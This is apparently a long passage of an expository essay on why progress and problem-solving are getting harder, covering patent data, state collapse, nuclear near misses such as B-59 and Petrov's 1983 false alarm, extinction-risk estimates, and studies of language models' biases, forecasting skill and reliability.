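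The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) that as knowledge accumulates, inventors must either study for longer or learn about less and rely on colleagues who know the rest. He gave the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

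Jones looked for these changes in American patents from 1975 to 1999:

| What he measured | What he found |
|---|---|
| Inventors named on each patent | Rose from an average of 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Age at first patent | Rose by about 0.66 years per decade |
| How often solo inventors changed fields between patents | Fell by about 6 per cent per decade |

If the trend in inventors' starting age continued for a century, they would start six to seven years later, which is about a sixth of a forty-year career.

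Jones also estimated how much knowledge a patent drew on by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that drew on more knowledge had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change fields. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones attributes this to career choice. Fewer people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so inventors in difficult fields study for about as long as others and specialise more.

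Each of these measures is indirect. Patent records don't include ages, so Jones matched inventors' names and postcodes to a website that lists birthdays. He found about 56,000 of some 224,000 inventors, and they weren't a random sample. Team size could also have grown because communication became cheaper or because companies became more generous with credit. Patent counts give trivial and important inventions equal weight. His explanation is still persuasive because several trends point the same way across most fields, as we would expect if there is more to learn.

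Teams relieve part of the burden, but the experiments on divided information suggest that a team is not equivalent to one person who knows everything its members know. A chemist and a biologist may each have half of an idea without either knowing that the other half exists.

### Progress without anyone understanding the whole

Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls. Chips improved at about the same rate over the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, because the industry hired more researchers and could afford to. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a design that takes 18 times as much work may still cost little per chip when billions are made.

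Most people also don't have to deal with the complexity that researchers do. A programmer can write a payroll system without knowing how a transistor works, and the clerk who uses it doesn't need to know how to program. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. This works until there is a failure that the hidden parts were supposed to prevent. When the valve stuck at Three Mile Island, the operators needed knowledge that they hadn't needed when using the control panel normally.

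Markets can coordinate people who know little about each other. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined tin becoming scarce. Its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome scarcity, bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over ten years. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but all five prices fell after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich paid. Ehrlich might have won in some other decades, since metal prices swing widely, but the long-term record shows little sign of metals running out.

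Homer-Dixon replies that markets work this well only when prices reflect costs. Nobody owns a river's flow or most of the ocean, so their users have little reason to conserve them. Markets also depend on courts, contract law and stable banks, which people have to design and maintain. His reply matters even more for catastrophes. A company that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic pays nothing for it unless a government makes it pay. To set that price, the government must first understand the danger and estimate the risk, whereas Hayek's manufacturers needed to know only the price of tin.

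### Fewer people to have ideas

If each researcher achieves less, steady progress requires more researchers, and the population may soon stop growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the fall in research productivity, worked out what would happen if the population shrank. A stable population requires slightly more than two children per woman. When he wrote, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

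In his model people produce both goods and ideas, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. If the population falls at a constant rate *η*, income per person rises from its present level *y*₀ towards a ceiling *y*\*:

*y*\*/*y*₀ = (1 + *g*/(*γη*))^(*γ*/*λ*)

Here *g* is the current growth rate of income per person, *γ* measures how strongly a larger population raises income through its ideas, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With *g* and *η* both at 1 per cent, *γ* at one-third and *λ* at 1, the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times current income. Other plausible values raise it to 1.9 times. Knowledge would get halfway to its own ceiling in roughly 85 to 133 years. Living standards stop rising while the population slowly disappears, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

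He says this is not a forecast. The world's population is still growing, and the United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s. Only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher, so the number of researchers could grow for a long time after the population starts to fall. People in his model never become poorer unless they also lose knowledge. In slides for a discussion at the Hoover Institution (Jones and Kortum 2022, *The End of Economic Growth?*), the economist Sam Kortum wrote of the last million people on Earth, "not sure I care if they're only 2 ...". That figure comes from a version of the model in which ideas don't get harder to find.

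A shrinking population would reduce the demand for solutions as well as the supply. Fewer people would use less water and land, and with fewer new ideas they would invent fewer new weapons. But existing weapons would remain, along with the risk of accidents with them. The loss of problem-solving ability would therefore matter most for old dangers that are still unsolved, and its effect would build over generations.

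### Whether AI has changed research productivity

Jones mentions automation and AI as one reason the model's predictions could be wrong, since machines might produce ideas even as the number of people fell. It is hard to tell from productivity figures whether this has begun. In one striking early result, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the data.

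*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower. AI may not have caused the higher output, since more ambitious scientists may have taken it up sooner, and more papers don't necessarily mean more advances. The narrowing is a reason for concern if groups find better solutions when their members explore different approaches, as they did in the experiments with the imaginary virus.

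Researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust large gains reported by users.

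Even a real gain from AI might not show up immediately in the economists' measure. They count researchers by dividing all research spending by a wage, so a salary's worth of spending on computing counts as another researcher. By this measure, AI raises research productivity only if results grow faster than combined spending on people and machines.

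## Collapses, near misses and recoveries

People usually repair the damage from blackouts and reactor accidents. Spain restarted its grid in April 2025 partly with electricity from France and Morocco, and the technicians who fixed CrowdStrike's crashed computers had telephones and transport that still worked. Each recovery relied on something outside the system that had failed, but nobody would be outside a worldwide failure to send help. The number of local failures is therefore weak evidence of the chance that civilisation as a whole will end, and a long record of repairs doesn't prove that civilisation is safe. Local failures may even make a larger one less likely, if engineers learn from them. Societies that ended, and wars that nearly began, are more direct evidence of the risk.

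### How states age

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) asked whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study deaths. One dataset, MOROS, gave start and end dates for 324 premodern states, and another, from the Seshat databank, covered 291.

The method compares the number of states that ended at each age with the number that reached that age. If 100 states reach their fiftieth year and two of them end during it, the hazard rate at that age is 2 per cent. An earlier study of 42 empires had found the same hazard at every age, but in both larger datasets the hazard rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) compares this with human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles about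 every six or seven years. If the risk to states kept doubling like that, none could last a thousand years, as the Byzantine Empire did.

The result also conflicts with the idea that the longer a human institution has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, attributes this idea to the essayist Nassim Taleb.

Mixing strong and weak states probably does not explain why the hazard rises with age, because weak states would tend to end first and leave the strong ones, making the average hazard fall. It could explain why the hazard levels off. The rise could instead appear because historians have missed many states that lasted only a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were.

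Separate evidence comes from the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, which went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse who worked on the study of states, writes for the BBC in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that shortly before these societies collapsed, they recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. Slower recovery is a common sign that a system is losing resilience.

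A society often survives the end of its state. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that a state's end date can mark a full collapse, a coup or a change of regime, such as Rome's change from republic to empire. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming states in which about 30 per cent ended through internal crisis and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Annexation might have changed little that peasants would notice, apart from who collected their taxes.

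Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, inequality, extractive institutions or growing complexity, as in Tainter's theory, might weaken states over two centuries. They didn't test which of these matters. Their study supports the view that societies can become fragile, but it doesn't show that the limits of human minds are the reason.

### Inequality instead of error

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which some people dominate others by force to control their labour and resources. He reserves "societal collapse" for cases in which government, economy and population all fail together, quickly and lastingly. By his count, the average state lasted 326 years and the average empire of more than a million square kilometres only 155, but most states ended without a societal collapse.

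In Kemp's account, societies weaken as wealth and power become concentrated. Elites compete for status and take more from everyone else, until a rebellion or a drought brings down a society that might once have survived it. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, gives the example of Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey. After about a thousand years of near equality, its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries. People abandoned it within a few more centuries.

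If Kemp is right, better reasoning might not have saved these societies, because their rulers profited from the policies that weakened them. He has broad evidence that inequality grew before societies collapsed, but weaker evidence that it caused the collapses. Inequality also grew in many societies that lasted, so a fair test would compare societies that collapsed with others of similar age and size that didn't. MOROS, as Kemp described it in 2024, did not yet record why each state had ended.

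Kemp also argues that collapse has often benefited ordinary people. According to Wismayer, people in the western Roman Empire were eight centimetres shorter by its end than earlier trends would have predicted, and people around the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. In Somalia, a decade after the government fell in 1991, deaths of mothers in childbirth had dropped by 30 per cent and infant deaths by 24 per cent. However, this comparison leaves out the famine of 1992, which killed about 200,000 people or more.

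He expects a modern collapse to be more harmful than earlier ones, because people now have nuclear weapons and depend on worldwide supplies of energy and food. His main remedy is to share power more widely. Stanford (2026) reports that he recommended democracy to its first-year students, and he told Wismayer that randomly chosen citizens should hear from experts and then decide on dangerous projects such as the first atomic test. That would address conflicts of interest, but the experiments on group judgement suggest that such juries would do worse if all their members heard the same mistaken experts.

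### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo, left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2012) describe extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on board. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft hunted one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. The United States had sent a notice explaining these signals, but it apparently never reached the crew. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedo.

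B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries were exhausted. The National Security Archive (2022) published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was on board. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, searchlights blinded him. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead and fired their cannons past the boat. Arkhipov said a captain in that position could have dived at once, believing war had begun.

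Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky had panicked and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

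The popular story is more dramatic. According to The National Interest's *Exposed*, a launch normally needed only two officers' approval, but Arkhipov happened to be on board and was entitled to a say. In some versions, he argues at length with Savitsky before the submarine surfaces. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, as saying in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

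The evidence for the order to use the torpedo is second-hand. Ketov was on another submarine, and the three members of B-59's crew who confirmed the order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov mentioned neither such an order nor his part in stopping it, and the commanders' report of December 1962 leaves out the incident. These omissions are weak evidence against the story, since the commanders tried to suppress it for almost forty years. It is also unclear whether the crew would have fired without permission from Moscow, or whether the United States would have answered one nuclear torpedo with a full attack.

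### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and its relations with the United States were very tense. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it could not have detected missiles until some minutes later.

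Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reconstructs the fault. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the American missile fields and a satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to reduce background light, but that night the angle increased it. This explanation is an inference, supported by the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite as a check the following year.

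Chatham House says Petrov then reported the alarm to his superiors as false, but the AI Incident Database records disagreement about whether he told them at all. He could not launch missiles himself. If he had passed on the alarm as real, the next step might have been a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. Senior officers and political leaders would still have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it before the reported missiles were due to land. Nobody can now know what they would have done, so it is unclear how close the world came to war that night.

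Petrov reasoned well about a rare event. An alarm about a surprise attack, like a positive test for a rare disease, is probably false, so he looked for independent evidence. Savitsky, as Ketov describes him, made the mistake Petrov avoided, but under far worse conditions. Both incidents ended safely because someone had time to think and saw information that the satellite or the frightened captain had missed. On B-59, it also helped that a man was physically blocking the captain's way.

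### From near misses to a probability

A simple way to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war is to multiply the number of near misses per year by the chance that each one leads to war. Kemp counts at least a dozen near misses since the invention of the atomic bomb. If there were exactly twelve in eighty years, and each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of war over that period would have been about 11 per cent, or 0.15 per cent a year. With a 10 per cent chance each, it would have been about 72 per cent, or 1.6 per cent a year.

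The absence of war favours the lower figure, but not by much. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 76 per cent confident in the lower one. The count of twelve is uncertain too. There may have been more near misses, because governments hide their mistakes, as the Soviet navy did with B-59. People who retell the known ones also tend to leave out the further safeguards that would have had to fail for war to begin.

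The record of near misses also suffers from survivorship bias. A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to count near misses, so every historian who studies the subject will find that humanity has survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes people underestimate the risks that would have wiped them out. If a thousand planets each had a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century and another thousand each had a 50 per cent chance, survivors in both groups would look back after one century and see no extinction on their own planet.

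But 990 of the safer planets would still have survivors, compared with about 500 of the dangerous ones. Survivors who don't know which kind of planet they live on could therefore reasonably conclude that it is probably one of the safer ones. Teruji Thomas, a philosopher, makes a similar but more careful argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The disagreement depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. The disagreement matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors.

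### Estimates of the hazard rate

The record for natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10 per cent. They also applied the method to the genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, and concluded that the natural rate is probably below one in 870,000 a year.

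They tested whether survivorship bias could have distorted this figure and judged that it probably had not. The figure also fits the rate at which other mammals have gone extinct. It implies a natural extinction risk of at most about one in 8,700 per century.

The same method is almost useless for human-made risks, because the record is so short. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the 10 per cent standard, surviving that long rules out only yearly extinction rates above about 2.8 per cent. The record for advanced AI or engineered viruses is even shorter.

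For these dangers there are only judgements. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, with most of the risk coming from AI and engineered pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked about a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Converting these figures and the Institute's earlier extinction forecasts into constant yearly rates makes them easier to compare:

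| Event | Estimate | Yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Below 0.00012% | Survival of the genus *Homo* |
| Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | 1% | 0.013% | Judgement |
| Extinction by 2100, experts | 6% | 0.08% | Judgement |
| Existential catastrophe within a century, Ord | 1 in 6 | 0.18% | Judgement |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045, superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | Judgement |
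| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045, experts | 5% | 0.24% | Judgement |

Even the lowest extinction forecast is about a hundred times the upper limit for natural extinction risk. With a gap that wide, human-made risk is probably greater than natural risk, although no record confirms any particular figure. Yearly rates are also misleading for AI, because much of the danger may come from the transition to advanced AI rather than recur each year.

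### Recovering from disaster

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century. European states, universities and trade mostly survived. Wages rose because workers were scarce, but the population took well over a century to recover. Destroyed cities have often recovered faster. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most Japanese cities returned to their earlier growth path within about fifteen years of the Second World War, and that even Hiroshima had done so by about 1975.

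These cases are limited guides to a global disaster. Hiroshima was in a country that could rebuild it, and the plague destroyed no farms or books. Indigenous societies in the Americas fared much worse after 1492, when epidemics arrived with conquest and forced labour. Their populations fell by perhaps 90 per cent, and many states never returned.

The hardest test would probably be the loss of harvests. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years after a nuclear war. Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, assuming international trade stopped. Boyd and Wilson (2023), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, found that Australia, New Zealand and a few other island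 countries could probably still grow enough food for their people. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued that seaweed, mushrooms and food made by bacteria could in principle feed everyone. That would require governments to cooperate and build factories quickly during a famine.

So a war could kill most of humanity and still leave hundreds of millions alive. Whether their descendants could rebuild an industrial society is less certain. They would have books, modern crop varieties and large amounts of refined metal in the ruins, none of which the first city-builders had. But Lewis Dartnell points out in *The Knowledge* (2014) that people have used up most of the easily reached coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution might have to depend on charcoal and water power. Small, scattered groups could also lose skills, as they do in Henrich's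 model. Kemp compares modern civilisation to a ladder without rungs, which people cannot climb back down because they have lost the older ways of living their ancestors could return to.

These arguments suggest that a nuclear war is much more likely to cause collapse than extinction. They apply less to a disease engineered to reach everyone, or to hostile machines that could keep hunting for survivors.

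### Misjudgement and rivalry

Better reasoning would help more with some dangers than others, depending on their cause. Some disasters come from misjudgement. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody wanted that result, and a better understanding of the physics would have prevented the surprise.

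In other cases people understand the danger and their interests still push them towards it. Game theorists illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states are developing a weapon, and winning the race is worth 100 to either of them. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning and there is no accident. If one skips its safety checks, it is sure to finish first, but there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that costs each state 100 and leaves no winner. If both skip them, the race is even again and the chance of an accident is 40 per cent. The average results, with the first state's listed first, are:

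| | Second state takes care | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state takes care** | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| **First state races** | 60, −20 | −10, −10 |

Each state is better off by 10 if it races, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with −10 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had been cautious. They know the exact chance of disaster and accept it, because a state that was cautious alone would be worse off.

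Better intelligence could help them find a way out, but they need the payoffs to change. If inspectors could reliably catch a state that races, and a treaty imposed a penalty greater than 10, taking care would be the better choice whatever the other state did. People cooperate more than this theory predicts. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), David Sally combined decades of experiments and found that people cooperated almost half the time, and more often when they could talk. But governments are less likely to trust each other when a mistake could lead to defeat in a war, and in a secret arms race neither side can be sure what the other is doing.

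### Technology that is dangerous by nature

A technology might also be so destructive and so easy to use that careful governments and good treaties would not be enough. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

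Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make an atomic explosion from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that beforehand. If a person could make one at home, a tiny minority would be enough to ruin the world, since even one person in a million is more than 8,000 people today.

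He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no authority can make states cooperate on global problems, and people have such varied motives that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

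Bostrom doesn't show that the urn contains a black ball, but past luck is poor evidence that it doesn't. Clever people could make matters worse because they would draw from the urn faster, though they might also recognise a dangerous ball sooner or invent a defence before anyone used it. To handle the worst cases, Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government. Either would give a future tyrant the means to stay in power permanently, and permanent tyranny might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

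## Whether machines reason better, and what reliance on them does

Machine intelligence can reduce the dangers of misjudgement only if it avoids the mistakes people make. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. A model could pick up human errors at either stage, so researchers have given models the tests that psychologists once gave to students and doctors.

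### Moral choices

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do more good overall. The models favoured inaction more often than a representative sample of 285 Americans did. An experiment with another 490 people confirmed this. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, which people didn't do. Someone who asked such a model whether to keep a promise, and later whether to break it, might get "no" both times.

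Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One version has the friend waiting for an instruction, and the model must decide whether to give it. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless someone stops him, and the model must decide whether to do so. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other, so the only thing the answers have in common is inaction. Larger models gave this pair of answers less often than smaller ones from the same family:

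| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3 per cent, but it chose to act in both versions of 22.7 per cent of the pairs, which is just as inconsistent. The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios likely to provoke the bias. All eight models were small or already old when the paper came out, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

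Small changes in presentation can affect such results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier comparisons between models and people were unsound.

### Familiar problems and new ones

Models usually do better on questions about probability. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave sixteen classic questions to models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. On the six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, newer models instead answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to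 only one. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback gave the newer models human preferences.

Most people commit the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem, but newer models do so much less often on similar problems. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no such errors, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 5 per cent and Mistral Large 10 per cent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 made the error in 18.8 per cent of its judgements and people in 58.5 per cent of theirs.

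Good results on a famous problem may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. It answered a classic conjunction problem correctly in all 500 trials, but got an adapted version with the same logic wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Across thirty conjunction problems, it made the conjunction error 54 per cent of the time. The most likely explanation is that its training data included the classic problem and its answer.

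Memorised answers can also hide a model's bias. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes an anchoring test that asks for the number of African countries after mentioning an arbitrary figure. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases, so there was no guess for the anchor to influence. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent word patterns in their training data. Good performance on the Linda problem, which textbooks have explained many times, may therefore not carry over to planning for an unprecedented accident.

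Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions designed to provoke six biases, and found no reliable improvement when they reasoned for longer. The models showed anchoring, as people do, but on four of the other biases all seven leaned the opposite way. These results are tentative because there were only five decisions per bias. GPT-5.1 also wrote about the same small amount of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan set.

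People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing several times and averaging. Jhang tried a version of this with language models, asking for several estimates in one answer. When he also asked for a weight on each estimate, the average error on base-rate problems rose by 2.75 percentage points. Asking for a step-by-step calculation brought the error close to its minimum. Step-by-step calculation works for medical tests, where the figures are known, but there are no agreed figures for the chance of a nuclear war.

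### Where the errors come from

Some of these errors probably come from human writing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with those of people on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models' errors varied by topic in much the same way as people's had before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with models having learned the errors from people, but the comparison covered only five topics.

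Other errors come from later training. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after developers adapted them for use as chatbots, and traced both the omission bias and the habit of answering "no" mainly to that adaptation. Developers can change this training more easily than they can change what people have written.

Some model errors have no close human equivalent. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* separates inherited biases from hallucination, in which a model presents invented answers as true. Models can also err in the opposite direction from people. People who judge several competing possibilities separately tend to give them probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B added up to 71 per cent on average.

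If people and machines make different errors, they can catch each other's. But institutions have had centuries to develop safeguards against human error, such as second signatures and cross-examination, and much less time to learn to check a machine whose answer may depend on how the options are labelled.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test than the classic problems, because nobody knows the answers in advance. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that people still outperformed AI, and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

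On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

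In July the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that the difference was not statistically significant. The author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

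He attributes the machines' success mainly to research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. It can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand, scoring its forecast, changing its instructions and trying again.

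That method needs past events to practise on, and there are none for human extinction. The Cup covers only about four months, and its human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested on forecasts many years ahead, the range at which Tetlock's experts did little better than chance.

Governments also need answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

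### Half the time and nearly always

Running a power grid also takes reliability, and a model that completes an impressive task once may not do so every time. METR measures the length of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In 2025 it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour with a 50 per cent success rate, but only tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate.

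Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested that such results roughly fit a constant hazard rate, with the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks of length *H*, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

P = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

Recent models can manage tasks that take a person many hours. The formula shows how much shorter the tasks must be if they are to succeed nearly always:

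| Required success rate | If *H* is 1 hour | If *H* is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 16 hours |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 5 hours |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 83 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and a model may be far more reliable on routine work than on METR's varied tasks. Machines could also check each other's work, as people do, but that helps only if they make different mistakes.

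### The same mistake everywhere

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Some of this agreement is expected, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models.

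Forecasting allows a rough comparison between models and people. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of his three models, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Under the formula for averaging correlated judges, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent people. Copies of one model can be nearly as redundant. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together did no better than one alone.

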